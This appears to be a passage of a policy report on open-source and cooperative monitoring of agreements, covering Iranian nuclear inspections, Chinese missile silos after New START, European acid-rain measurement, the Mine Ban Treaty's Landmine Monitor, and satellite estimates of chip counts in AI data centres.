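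Without public images, intelligence agencies would still have had their own, so the public would have lost the most. The IAEA could have kept buying commercial images unless the companies withheld them, as Planet did for much of the 2026 war. Governments would probably still have asked for inspections, because they most want to know how much uranium Iran has and where it is.

Images have not given negotiators an agreed set of facts either. Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) warned that without inspectors, diplomacy would depend on each country's own intelligence, with no common facts. When American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva in February 2026, Grossi attended to advise them on verification.

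Outside analysts also need the inspectors' numbers. In September 2025 the Institute for Science and International Security used IAEA reports to estimate that the June strikes had disabled nearly 22,000 centrifuges, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). The agency has not been able to count new centrifuges at the workshops since 2021, so outside estimates of how many Iran has left will become less reliable the longer inspectors are absent.

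## Chinese missile silos and the end of New START

Missile silos are much easier to count from above than Iran's uranium. A silo for an American Minuteman missile is about 24 metres deep, and digging one leaves roughly 1,100 cubic metres of earth. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) adds that countries build silos to similar designs and usually far from cities. This helped analysts recognise the Chinese silos, although China had never built them on such a scale. In August 2021, weeks after analysts found silo fields near Yumen and Hami, Rod Lee of the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute reported a likely third field near Hanggin Banner. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025) puts the number of new silos at about 350.

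The number of missiles inside the silos is far less certain. Patton and Podvig cite independent experts who estimated that China had loaded only about 30 silos. Analysts cannot see through a closed lid, so they have to observe the loading itself. An American laboratory estimated in 2000 that loading a Russian SS-18 missile took about 12 hours. The work needs cranes and heavy vehicles that commercial satellites can see, but analysts may never learn of a loading that no satellite photographed.

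Morić and Korda say it "remains unknown" whether commercial satellites can reliably distinguish a loaded silo from an empty one. Even an open hatch may not show whether a missile is inside. They include a commercial image of a submarine with its missile hatches open, in which five bumps could be either missile canisters or protective water seals.

### Did the finding affect negotiations?

The United States had long said that China planned to expand its missile force, but was reluctant to release its evidence. In *Exploring Options for Missile Verification* (2022), Podvig and Decker Eveleth describe how American officials publicly confirmed what the independent analysts had found. The officials could then discuss the silos without revealing what their own satellites could see. Morić and Korda think the US government probably already knew about many of the silos.

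The discovery of the silos helped Washington argue publicly for a deal that includes China, but the United States was already demanding one. In July 2020, a year before the discovery, *Verification After the New START Treaty* (Smith, 2020) described President Trump's wish to include China's nuclear forces in future agreements. Secretary of State Marco Rubio repeated the demand in February 2026, citing China's "vast and rapidly growing stockpile".

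China says it refuses to negotiate limits because its arsenal is far smaller than the American and Russian ones, according to Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026). A better count of silos does not answer that objection. The United States can cite the analysts' figure of 350 silos as evidence of a huge expansion, while China can cite their figure of 30 loaded silos as evidence that it is still far behind. Public statements do not show whether American diplomats have privately raised these figures with their Chinese counterparts. If they have, the figures have not persuaded China to negotiate limits.

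### What New START supplied

New START allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It capped launchers at 800, including empty ones. Besides allowing inspections, the two governments updated their declarations twice a year, reported each new launcher that left the factory and shared flight data from up to five missile launches a year. A government that scrapped a bomber had to cut up the fuselage and leave it in the open for at least 60 days so the other side's satellites could see it.

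Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, although the United States and Russia extended the treaty for five years in 2021. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation. He said Russia could not admit American inspectors while the United States and its allies openly sought its defeat in Ukraine. The United States responded by withholding its own data, notifications and missile flight information. Both governments said they would keep to the treaty's limits, but for its last three years neither helped the other verify this.

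In January 2025 the State Department still had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the limits. Morić and Korda take this as evidence that remote monitoring can detect large violations. It is fairly good evidence, since no inspector had visited for nearly five years. But the US government was relying on its own intelligence, so we can learn little from its confidence about what commercial images could do alone.

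### After the expiry

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump called the idea good but never formally accepted it. The two governments did agree to restore high-level military contacts. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) cites an Axios report that negotiators had discussed observing the limits informally for six months. The Kremlin's spokesman replied that any extension would have to be formal.

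Later that month, American and Russian officials met in Geneva to discuss a treaty with more members, and the Americans planned a similar meeting with China for the next day. Fakti.bg (2026), a Bulgarian news site relaying Reuters, adds that Russia wanted any new agreement to take account of British and French weapons. In mid-November, Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) still described China as resisting a three-way treaty.

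There has been some movement on the narrower subject of risk reduction. Blinova (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, written for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, says that Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that month on the need to reduce nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) followed in December. Risk reduction can mean hotlines or warnings of missile tests, so these talks could succeed without restoring any of the information New START supplied.

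Open-source monitoring does not seem to have caused the treaty's collapse. Putin blamed the war in Ukraine for the suspension, and American officials said they refused to extend the limits because China was not included. By contrast, during the Open Skies withdrawal, an American official argued that commercial images made the treaty unnecessary.

### Independent estimates without treaty data

The Federation of American Scientists, where Korda works, estimates the size of every country's nuclear arsenal from official documents, testimony, freedom-of-information releases and satellite images. It estimated that the United States had 1,770 deployed warheads in 2025 and Russia had 1,718. Both figures are above the treaty limit of 1,550, but they do not imply cheating. Most of the difference is probably because New START counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry.

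Morić and Korda do not say whether analysts had depended on treaty data to calibrate such estimates, correcting their methods whenever a declared figure proved them wrong. They describe the loss of this data mainly as a problem for governments, which will have fewer "verifiable data points" and will tend to assume the worst. They think the United States loses more than Russia, because it has no comparable view into Russia's more secretive programme. They also warn that without data exchanges it becomes harder to check whether both countries are keeping to the limits.

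Open-source estimates will probably still depend partly on official declarations. If satellite images show 300 missiles that can each carry one to four warheads, the total could be between 300 and 1,200 warheads. If the owner declares 700, analysts know the average is about 2.3 per missile and can look for the mix of loadings that would produce it. As the last declaration ages, the plausible range widens again. Patton and Podvig suggest that the United States and Russia resume publishing their treaty totals, even without a new agreement. Outsiders could not fully check the totals, but they could look for contradictions.

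### How a government could prove that a silo is empty

Patton and Podvig, writing for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, describe how demonstrative verification could work with tools that anyone can use. In their main example, a state with 300 silos promises to keep missiles in no more than 100 of them.

1. The government publishes the name and coordinates of all 300 silos.
2. It makes a secret list of the 200 silos it says are empty, and adds a long random number to each entry. It then puts every entry through a hash function, which turns text into a code that nobody can feasibly turn back. It publishes the 200 codes. Any later change to an entry would produce a different code, so the government cannot quietly alter its list. Without the random numbers, anyone could hash the 300 silo names and see which ones matched.
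3. On the day before a demonstration, a public random number picks two entries. One possible source is a service at the University of Chile, which uses earthquake signals and data from Santiago's public transport. The government reveals both entries, and anyone can recompute their codes. The same random number then decides which of the two silos the government must open.
4. The government opens that silo while commercial satellites pass overhead.

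Satellites may struggle to see inside a silo, so Patton and Podvig suggest lighting the shaft. Leaving the lid open for a long time might be enough by itself, because a government is unlikely to expose a missile and its warheads to the weather. A film crew could also livestream the opening, with a live radio broadcast in the background to prove the time. To confirm the location, the crew would paint a pattern near the silo that satellites could photograph even a week or more later.

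The procedure would appeal to a country like China because it hides nearly everything else. The government never discloses how far below its limit it is or which of the other silos hold missiles. The United States once considered scattering 310 missiles among 5,800 shelters to create this kind of uncertainty for an attacker. Patton and Podvig calculate that a demonstration every six months would reveal only 20 empty silos in ten years, but each draw names two silos, so the true figure could be 40.

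They also say that a day's notice is too short for anyone to remove a missile from the chosen silo. But they estimate several hours to take off the warheads and several more to lift out the missile, so a determined crew might manage both in a day. The crew would have to do this while analysts around the world knew which silo to watch. Satellite pictures taken between the draw and the opening would largely remove this risk.

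### How soon cheating would come to light

Patton and Podvig do not calculate the odds of exposing a violation, so the following arithmetic is not theirs. Suppose the state deploys 150 missiles instead of 100. Only 150 silos are then empty, but the list must have 200 entries, so 50 must be false. If the false entries name loaded silos, each draw has a 25 per cent chance (50 ÷ 200) of selecting a loaded silo. The chance of selecting at least one in n draws is 1 − 0.75ⁿ.

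| Missiles deployed | False entries | One draw | Four draws (two years) | Eight draws (four years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 10 | 5% | 19% | 34% |
| 150 | 50 | 25% | 68% | 90% |
| 200 | 100 | 50% | 94% | 99.6% |

The procedure can expose large violations, though slowly, but is likely to miss small ones. A state with 50 extra loaded silos could try to hide them by emptying them before each demonstration and refilling them afterwards. Patton and Podvig point out that this would take 100 loading and unloading operations every six months, which satellites would probably detect.

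But the state could cheat more easily by listing 50 of its empty silos twice instead of naming loaded ones. Every silo it opened would then be empty. Patton and Podvig would guard against this by drawing two entries at a time, because a repeated name would prove fraud. Half of the 200 entries would belong to a repeated pair, and if the first pick were one of these, the second would have a 1 in 200 chance of matching it. The chance of exposure would be 0.25 per cent in each draw, or about 2 per cent over four years, compared with 90 per cent if the false entries named loaded silos.

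Patton and Podvig acknowledge that this chance is small. Revealing 20 entries at a time would raise it to about 39 per cent per draw, but the government would give away the location of up to 20 empty silos every six months. A state that wants to hide its missiles among empty silos may refuse to disclose this.

A government that drew a loaded silo would also be unlikely to open it. It would probably postpone the demonstration and blame the weather or a safety problem. Podvig argues that a state's refusal to cooperate is the best evidence of a violation in most compliance disputes. A cancelled demonstration would make other governments suspicious, but they would have no agreed way to demand another.

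### Cooperative technical means

Morić and Korda's proposal needs at least two governments to agree, though not necessarily in a treaty. They define "cooperative technical means" as measures that states take to help each other monitor an agreement remotely. The United States and Russia would first recommit to the New START limits, resume exchanging data and notifications, and promise not to interfere with each other's satellites. They would also set up a body to settle technical disputes.

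Then each side would start showing its weapons to the other's satellites. The inspecting side would choose a silo and set a time for its owner to open it. Crews would remove a missile's nose cover to expose the reentry vehicles, so that the inspecting side could count warheads by satellite. Satellites could not distinguish real warheads from decoys, but the count would set an upper limit on the number of real ones.

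Bombers and mobile launchers would carry large painted codes because some existing distinguishing features are too small to see. The fin that marks a nuclear-capable B-52 is about 30 centimetres long, a single pixel in a good commercial image. At weapons stores, crews could lay metal chains across the access roads, and radar satellites would detect when a truck had moved them.

Commercial images would give the parties a common standard. Podvig and Eveleth explain that anything visible to a commercial satellite is also visible to a major power's spy satellites, so negotiators can design procedures around commercial capabilities without revealing secret ones. Yet they expect each government to base its own judgments on systems it controls. In the dispute over the INF Treaty, the United States apparently showed Russia commercial images of a missile test site, and Russia used commercial images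 of American factories, but neither effort helped resolve the dispute.

Morić and Korda write that open-source analysis inspired their proposal. This modestly supports the stepping-stone claim, because methods that outsiders developed to watch unwilling governments now appear in designs for an agreement. But these are still researchers' designs, and the obstacle in 2026 was the governments' disagreement over who should take part.

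### Critics who want stricter inspection

Smith, who analysed New START for the Senate Intelligence Committee, thinks even that treaty's inspections were too weak. Ten warhead inspections a year covered only 2 to 3 per cent of the force. If inspectors found one missile with an extra warhead, they could not tell whether Russia had exceeded its overall limit. Smith accepts that Russia appeared to comply, but points out that anything successfully hidden would not have been found.

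Smith worries most that the treaty let both countries deploy missiles with fewer warheads than they could carry, keep the spares in storage and add them in a crisis. More inspections would not have prevented this, because it was legal. Smith would return to the original START treaty's rule, which counted every missile of a given type as carrying the same number of warheads, based on that type's flight tests.

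Morić and Korda also suggest counting a fixed number of warheads per missile, though for a different reason. If every missile of one type counts as three warheads, 100 missiles count as 300 however many warheads they carry, and nobody needs to inspect them. The rule would partly address Smith's worry about stored warheads and make it easier to rely on satellites.

Morić and Korda disagree with Smith about mobile missiles. They say that countries build mobile launchers in a few well-known buildings, which satellites can watch. Smith thinks Russia could secretly build them in ordinary-looking truck factories. He wants inspectors back at the gates of missile plants such as Votkinsk, and notes that monitoring there and at an American plant in Utah cost the United States only $12.4 million a year. Smith recognises that inspectors at a declared plant would not find a secret one either, and he leaves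 that task to intelligence agencies. His stricter rules would still give a much better count of the missiles that Russia builds openly, but Russia has refused even the weaker inspections since 2023.

### If a display replaces a treaty

Patton and Podvig say that demonstrative verification "cannot replace" treaty verification, and hope that it will help governments return to formal agreements. But a government might prefer to keep using demonstrations instead of negotiating a treaty, because it chooses which weapons to show, can stop without breaking a treaty, and does not have to let anyone in. China, for example, could open one silo every six months and win credit for restraint while refusing to discuss its mobile missiles and submarines. The experiments on voluntary environmental programmes suggest that the public might then press less hard for binding rules.

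The danger of a display depends on what it would replace. Since 2023 neither the United States nor Russia has given the other any treaty data, so a regular display by either would be an improvement. A display would do more harm if rivals were ready to negotiate inspections and it gave one of them an excuse to stop. A government could reduce this risk by giving its pledge an end date and offering talks on inspections before renewing it.

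SALT II offers some reassurance that remote monitoring does not stop countries from seeking further agreements. The United States never ratified the treaty, but both superpowers observed it until 1986, relying on satellites and other intelligence instead of inspectors. The following year they signed the INF Treaty, which included on-site inspections, although the change in Soviet leadership probably explains that treaty better than anything learned from satellites.

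## Acid rain and landmines: monitoring by scientists and campaigners

Governments resist inspection of their missiles partly because they fear it would help an attacker. This fear mattered much less in the agreements on acid rain and landmines. European governments measured acid rain together for years before they agreed to reduce it. For landmines, governments agreed on a ban first, and campaign groups then did most of the monitoring.

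### How Europe measured acid rain

In 1947 European scientists set up a network of stations to measure the nutrients that reached farmland from the air. Swedish scientists later found that rain was gradually becoming more acidic. Burning coal and oil releases sulphur dioxide, which turns into acid in the atmosphere. In 1968 the Swedish soil scientist Svante Odén suggested that this sulphur could harm nature far from its source. *Introduction to the European Monitoring and Evaluation Programme (EMEP)* (Tørseth et al., 2012) describes his hypothesis as the basis for the joint research that followed.

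The Swedish work was close to open-source monitoring because scientists could collect rain at home without asking the countries whose power stations they suspected. But they could not yet show how much of the sulphur came from abroad. According to NILU, the Norwegian air research institute, the idea that one country's industry could pollute another was contentious, and researchers who claimed it had to prove it.

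According to IVL, the Swedish Environmental Research Institute, the Swedish government raised the problem abroad within weeks and presented a case study at the UN environment conference in Stockholm in 1972. That year the OECD, an organisation of mostly Western industrial countries, began a project to measure how far the pollution travelled. The final report, which NILU compiled in 1977, showed that sulphur travelled long distances and that a country could do very little about acid rain on its own.

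Also in 1977, the UN Economic Commission for Europe, which had members on both sides of the Iron Curtain, started the European Monitoring and Evaluation Programme (EMEP). UNECE (2019), the commission's own account, traces the programme to scientists' need to compare data across borders. It took over the OECD project's stations, according to EMEP (2012). Two years later, governments signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution, which set no figures for emissions cuts. IVL credits a Soviet initiative and strong Norwegian engagement with opening the negotiations. Moscow was looking for subjects on which East and West could cooperate, so its reasons were probably as much diplomatic as environmental.

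EMEP was a shared monitoring programme that governments chose to join. National laboratories analysed the samples, while international centres coordinated their work and modelled how the pollution moved. In 1984 the governments agreed a protocol to finance the programme over the long term.

### From measurements to national limits

A rain gauge in Norway can show how much sulphur fell there but not where it came from. AirClim's *The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution*, by a Swedish environmental group, notes that separating domestic from foreign pollution was difficult at first. EMEP did it with "source-receptor matrices", tables that show how much of each country's pollution falls on every other country. Modellers combined the emissions that governments reported with weather data, calculated where the sulphur should fall, and compared the results with the stations' measurements.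 In symbols:

Dᵢ = bᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼEⱼ

Here Dᵢ is the sulphur that falls on country i, Eⱼ is the sulphur that country j emits, and aᵢⱼ is the fraction of j's emissions that falls on i. The term bᵢ is the sulphur falling on i that the modellers cannot trace to any country.

An invented example with three countries, in which all the sulphur is traced, shows why negotiators wanted these tables. The figures are in thousands of tonnes a year.

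| Source | Emissions | Fraction that falls on North | Amount that falls on North |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| West | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| South | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| Total | 2,100 | | 100 |

Suppose North's lakes can tolerate only 60. If all three countries cut their emissions by 30 per cent, 70 will still fall on North. To reach 60 alone, North would have to end all its own emissions. But if West cuts by 60 per cent and North by 25 per cent, North receives exactly 60, and South does not have to cut. A tonne that West removes helps North five times as much as a tonne that South removes.

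At first, governments did not use the tables in this way. The 1985 Helsinki protocol set the same target for every member, a cut of at least 30 per cent between 1980 and 1993. Members could apply the cut either to their total sulphur emissions or to the amount that crossed their borders. The second option suited a country as large as the Soviet Union, which could comply by cutting emissions in its western regions. Britain and Poland did not sign.

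The second sulphur protocol, in 1994, relied much more heavily on the EMEP tables. At a conference in Stockholm in 1982, scientists had estimated that sensitive lakes and rivers could tolerate less than 3 to 5 kilograms of sulphur per hectare a year, according to AirClim's *Looking back over 40 years*. Governments later mapped such limits across Europe and aimed to close 60 per cent of the gap between the limits and the amount of sulphur that actually fell. Modellers used the tables to search for the cheapest combination of national cuts. Germany agreed to cut its emissions by 83 per cent from 1980 levels by 2000, Spain by 35 per cent, and Britain by 50 per cent, rising to 80 per cent by 2010. Governments still bargained over these figures, but each could see how its own cut would help its neighbours.

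A further protocol in 1999 covered several pollutants and aimed to cut Europe's sulphur emissions by 63 per cent between 1990 and 2010, nitrogen oxides by 41 per cent and ammonia by 17 per cent. Sulphur emissions have since fallen by about 80 per cent or more from their peak. The protocols explain only part of this fall, because formerly communist countries also closed old factories and much of Europe switched from coal to gas or nuclear power.

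The tables were less useful for catching a government that cheated, since each country reported its own emissions. In the example, if West emitted 1,000 but declared 900, the model would predict that 95 would fall on North, while North's stations would measure 100. An unusually wet year could also explain this 5 per cent gap.

### Did shared data change governments' positions?

West Germany had the OECD findings from 1977 but strongly opposed international action until 1982, when it surprised a meeting of environment ministers by urging all countries to tackle air pollution at its source. By that time, many Germans feared that acid rain was killing their own forests, and another OECD study had estimated that the economic gains from halving Western Europe's sulphur emissions could be up to six times the costs. Britain took part in the same measurements but did not join the first sulphur protocol.

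The shared data did not make governments want cuts, at least not quickly. The 1979 convention might well have happened without EMEP, given the Soviet interest. The 1994 limits are better evidence for the stepping-stone claim, because negotiators could not have worked out different cuts for each country without the tables. EMEP still describes its main task as giving governments the scientific information they need to develop and evaluate protocols.

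### How the Mine Ban Treaty handles suspected violations

Governments adopted the Mine Ban Treaty in September 1997. Members may not use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, and they report on their own progress every year. The treaty has no inspectorate to make routine visits to arms depots or factories.

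A member that suspects another can ask it for clarification through the UN Secretary-General, and the other government has 28 days to answer. If doubts remain, a majority of members at a meeting can send up to nine experts on a fact-finding mission. The accused government cannot veto the mission, but it can restrict access to protect sensitive equipment and areas. The experts can stay for up to 14 days, with no more than seven at any one site. Members do not appear to have ever sent such a mission.

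The order of events suggests that negotiators were not relying on outsiders to monitor compliance when they accepted these weak terms. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines created Landmine Monitor, its research project, in June 1998, nine months after governments adopted the text. Governments had discussed verification at a meeting near Bonn in April 1997. Some wanted detailed rules like those in arms control treaties, while others saw the ban as a humanitarian agreement and cared more about a clear prohibition. The clarification procedure and the fact-finding missions were a compromise between these two groups.

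The campaign had existed since 1992, and its six founding groups included Human Rights Watch and the Mines Advisory Group, so negotiators could expect someone to keep reporting violations. This may have made the compromise easier to accept. But stricter terms would have been hard to get anyway. They would also have achieved less than they do for missiles, because mines are small and cheap, and inspectors could search a country's main depots and still miss thousands.

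### How campaigners check the ban

More than a dozen researchers covered over 30 countries for the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025*. They collect public information, such as government statements, press reports and soldiers' social media posts. Some make field visits, but the Monitor does not send anyone into war zones. Five campaign and aid groups review the drafts with the editors, and governments can submit corrections. The campaign calls the Monitor the Mine Ban Treaty's "de facto monitoring regime" but adds that it is neither a technical verification system nor a formal inspection regime.

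Mines suit this method because they injure people who can report them, and Dai expected treaties to leave monitoring to outsiders in such cases. Undeclared stocks are much harder to find because a stored mine injures nobody. The treaty's figure of more than 55 million mines destroyed by 94 countries therefore depends heavily on what governments have declared.

Governments also pay for much of the Monitor. Its donors in 2025 were Australia, Austria, Canada, France, Germany, Luxembourg, Norway, Switzerland, the Holy See and the United States, along with private donors. The United States is not a member of the treaty, and its money could pay only for research on subjects such as casualties and clearance, not for research on who was using or producing mines. The same edition still criticised the American transfer of mines to Ukraine in late 2024. However, the Monitor would be vulnerable if several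 of its donors lost interest in the ban at the same time. Mine clearance and related work also depend on a few governments. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that five donors provided 62 per cent of international funding for this work in 2025, and that an American freeze on foreign aid disrupted programmes worldwide.

The Monitor's findings can become firmer over time, as they did for Ukraine, a treaty member. In 2025 the Monitor reported growing signs that Ukrainian forces were using antipersonnel mines, based mainly on soldiers' own posts, but said the scale was unclear. Human Rights Watch's *statement on compliance to the mine ban treaty intersessional meeting* (2026) still used the words "if confirmed" that June. By November, Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), which presents the latest edition of the Monitor, stated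 outright that Ukraine had acquired, produced and used newly made mines in violation of the treaty. Ukraine had failed to file its annual report, so soldiers' posts revealed more than its official declarations did.

The Monitor's researchers also grade their evidence. They list the United States in the 2026 edition as only "possibly" a recent user of landmines. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) explains that open-source researchers had found images suggesting that American forces scattered antivehicle mines in Iran in March.

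### A dispute on the Thai-Cambodian border

A dispute between Thailand and Cambodia has tested both the formal procedure and the outside monitors. On 16 July 2025, three Thai soldiers on patrol near the border were caught in a mine blast. Thailand accused Cambodia, also a treaty member, of recently laying the mine. After another blast a week later, the two countries fought for four days.

On 24 July Thailand asked for clarification through the UN Secretary-General. It later sent him more evidence, briefed 40 diplomats in Geneva and gave the campaign a copy of its submission to the treaty's compliance committee. Cambodia denied the charge in October, saying the mines were old and lay on its own side of the border. A British-based mine expert who had worked in Cambodia studied photographs of the mines and told Reuters they had been in the ground for a few months at most.

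The Committee on Cooperative Compliance could consider informally whether the charge was credible. Cambodia was one of its five members in June 2025, a month before the first blast, according to the committee's *Preliminary Observations* (2025).

In December 2025 the International Campaign to Ban Landmines told treaty members that it had carried out its own research mission. In June 2026 Human Rights Watch was still urging the two governments to investigate together, with neutral outsiders if appropriate. That month the Thai army took observers from ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional organisation, to one of the sites and briefed them on the alleged mine use (The Nation, *Thailand opens border area to ASEAN observers near Preah Vihear*, 2026). The observers were therefore seeing the evidence on a visit hosted by the side making the allegation. In November 2026 the Monitor still listed mine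 use in the area as reported but unconfirmed, according to The National.

The photographs support Thailand's claim that the mines were new, but they do not show who laid them. A fact-finding mission could have interviewed soldiers on both sides and examined the mines before anyone moved them. Sixteen months later, much of that evidence is probably gone. Thailand used the formal procedure even though outside monitors existed, which counts against the claim that open-source monitoring replaces formal agreements. Too few governments were willing to take the procedure further.

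### When security interests changed

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty because of the growing military threat from Russia and Belarus. Finland followed in April. The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* describes these as the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. The Marshall Islands, Tonga and Lebanon joined over roughly the same period, leaving the treaty with 162 members.

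The governments that left were worried about Russia, not about weak verification. Russia had never joined the treaty, and its use of mines in Ukraine was already public knowledge. The Monitor had identified at least 13 types of antipersonnel mine that Russian forces had used there. The departing governments also did not cite any new discovery about the usefulness of mines. Latvia's armed forces advised against withdrawal in January 2024, and the Estonian commander said in December 2024 that there was no need for it. In October 2024 Finland joined other Nordic countries in reaffirming its commitment to the treaty, less than six months before its prime minister announced that it would leave.

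Publicity about Russian mines may have made withdrawal from the ban easier to defend, since voters could see that the likely attacker was not observing it. This resembles Carnegie and Carson's warning about exposing violations that nobody can stop. But Russia's neighbours would have known about the mines without campaigners, because they had intelligence services and the war was close by.

Campaigners presented a petition with more than 80,000 signatures, but none of the five governments changed its mind. Poland now plans to acquire almost 15 million mines, more than a quarter of the number the treaty's members have destroyed since it began. Finland plans to begin producing a million in 2028. Neither government has to file the treaty's annual reports any more, so outside monitoring of their programmes has become more important. Human Rights Watch already lists Poland among the countries that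 appear to be producing or developing mines.

Ukraine could not legally leave the Mine Ban Treaty during a war, so in July 2025 it declared it was suspending the treaty. The other members rejected this in December, and Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* names six governments that lodged formal objections, including Norway and Austria. Ukraine continued to use mines. The Landmine Monitor's evidence gave these governments grounds to object, but few of them wanted to punish a country defending itself against invasion.

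Public reporting seems to work better on governments that have no strong reason to keep their mines, but even then it can be slow. Greece had little military interest in keeping its mines, yet it missed its 2008 deadline for destroying its stocks. The Monitor continued to report the violation, and in 2024, 16 years after the deadline, Greece began sending mines to Croatia for destruction. Human Rights Watch reported significant progress in June 2026, although some mines remained.

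### Monitoring with and without governments

Negotiators could use EMEP's figures directly because governments had helped produce them. A British minister who disliked the results could not easily dismiss them as Swedish propaganda when British laboratories had contributed data. Landmine Monitor lacks this protection, and Ukraine or Russia can ignore it. But its researchers can write about governments that refuse to take part, whereas EMEP's modellers depended on governments for emissions figures, and a government could obstruct them by withholding its own.

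Neither method transfers easily to secret military programmes. Sulphur crosses borders whether or not governments consent, so Norway could measure part of Britain's pollution on its own territory. Seismic waves from nuclear tests also cross borders, but a missile in a closed silo gives off nothing comparable for neighbours to measure. Publishing a power station's sulphur emissions also does little to help an enemy attack it. Mines are military weapons, but their victims reveal where someone has used them, and most treaty members had decided they could do without mines. A government with a secret weapons programme usually wants the weapon, and outsiders may see no sign of it until the government tests or uses it.

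Europe's approach to acid rain may be easier to copy. Governments joined a measuring programme before they promised to cut emissions, so a reluctant country could take part without giving up its position. The seismologists who designed the test-ban network from 1976 worked in a similar way. For missiles, rival governments could first agree on how to count silos and estimate warheads from satellite images, and leave limits for later. China could join such a group without accepting a ceiling on its arsenal, but it would probably have to discuss which of its new silos are empty, information it now keeps secret.

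## What outsiders can see of AI data centres

Companies train and run advanced AI systems in data centres, large buildings full of specialised chips. No treaty limits these buildings or their processing capacity (compute), so people who count data centres from outside are monitoring rather than verifying, as Korda was when he counted silos at Hami. Governments that wanted to limit AI would probably need to start from a count of the chips, and independent researchers already publish a partial one.

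### Why large sites are hard to hide

AI chips give off a lot of heat. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from the non-profit research institute Epoch AI, describes a standard rack of 72 Nvidia chips that is a little over two metres tall and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Sites full of such racks need so much cooling equipment that most operators put it on the roof or around the building, where satellites can photograph it.

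A data centre usually has rows of backup diesel generators beside it and a substation nearby, whereas a warehouse of the same size has trucks and loading bays. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) compares the power use of a site with hundreds of thousands of chips to that of a small city. It also says it is unlikely that any large data centre today gets its power through buried lines.

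American developers also need air quality permits for diesel generators and gas turbines, and many local governments put the applications online. An application may give the number and capacity of the generators, the planned number of buildings, the address and the owner.

Outsiders have time to observe a data centre while it is being built. In 2025 Epoch found that large sites took between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to a gigawatt of power. Before the roof goes on, satellite images of the foundations may show how many rows of racks the owner plans to install.

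### From a cleared field to a chip count

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts find data centres and estimate how many chips they hold. The analysts usually start with a tip from a news story, a company announcement or a social media post. After the New York Times reported that Amazon was building in Mississippi, they searched satellite images of Madison County and found a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings on it matched an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana.

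The analysts then buy a sharper image, with pixels of 30 centimetres or less, and count the cooling units and their fans. From the number and size of a unit's fans, they estimate how much heat it can remove, using a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. At a Google building in Omaha they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

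The next step is to work out the IT power, which is the electricity the computing equipment can use:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from lights and power supplies, which the cooling system also removes. Epoch estimates the power of the whole facility by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence.

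Finally, the analysts convert power into chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for other computing equipment)

Epoch uses an overhead of 1.74 for many chips, meaning that each chip takes up 1.74 times its own power draw. A site with 100 megawatts of IT power and chips that draw one kilowatt each would hold about 57,000 of them. The analysts rarely know which chips are inside, so they infer the type from what the owner was buying about three months earlier. They express the total in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak performance.

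Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies this method to a campus in Inner Mongolia. The analysts left out one of its three zones because it lacked the cooling that AI chips need. They judged that the first building was operating in June 2025, partly because some of its fans appeared as coloured streaks in the image. A satellite can record each colour at a slightly different moment, which makes a moving fan blur this way. In March 2026 they saw water vapour above that building but not above a second one, which still had a crane over it, so they did not count the second until May. By August they had counted three working buildings, with 170 megawatts of IT power and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s.

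Outsiders could partly check the power estimate. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish press account, reports that Epoch put the capacity of four buildings, including one not yet in use, at 286 megawatts. Estimates based on the substation and the backup generators were 304 and 230 megawatts respectively. The chip count is less certain because Epoch derived it from Huawei's chip sales and a report that about 76 per cent of the racks in the area were occupied. If the racks were full, the same buildings would hold about a third more compute.

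### How accurate are the estimates?

Epoch has found the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and its estimates were nearly perfect in both. Where it had some other figure to compare with, such as a power estimate based on a known number of chips, the model's results fell between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. But Epoch had adjusted the model to fit some of this data, so the comparison is not an independent test. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate.

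Misidentifying the equipment can cause a larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which they recognised as unrealistic for a building of that size. They might not notice a smaller mistake of the same kind.

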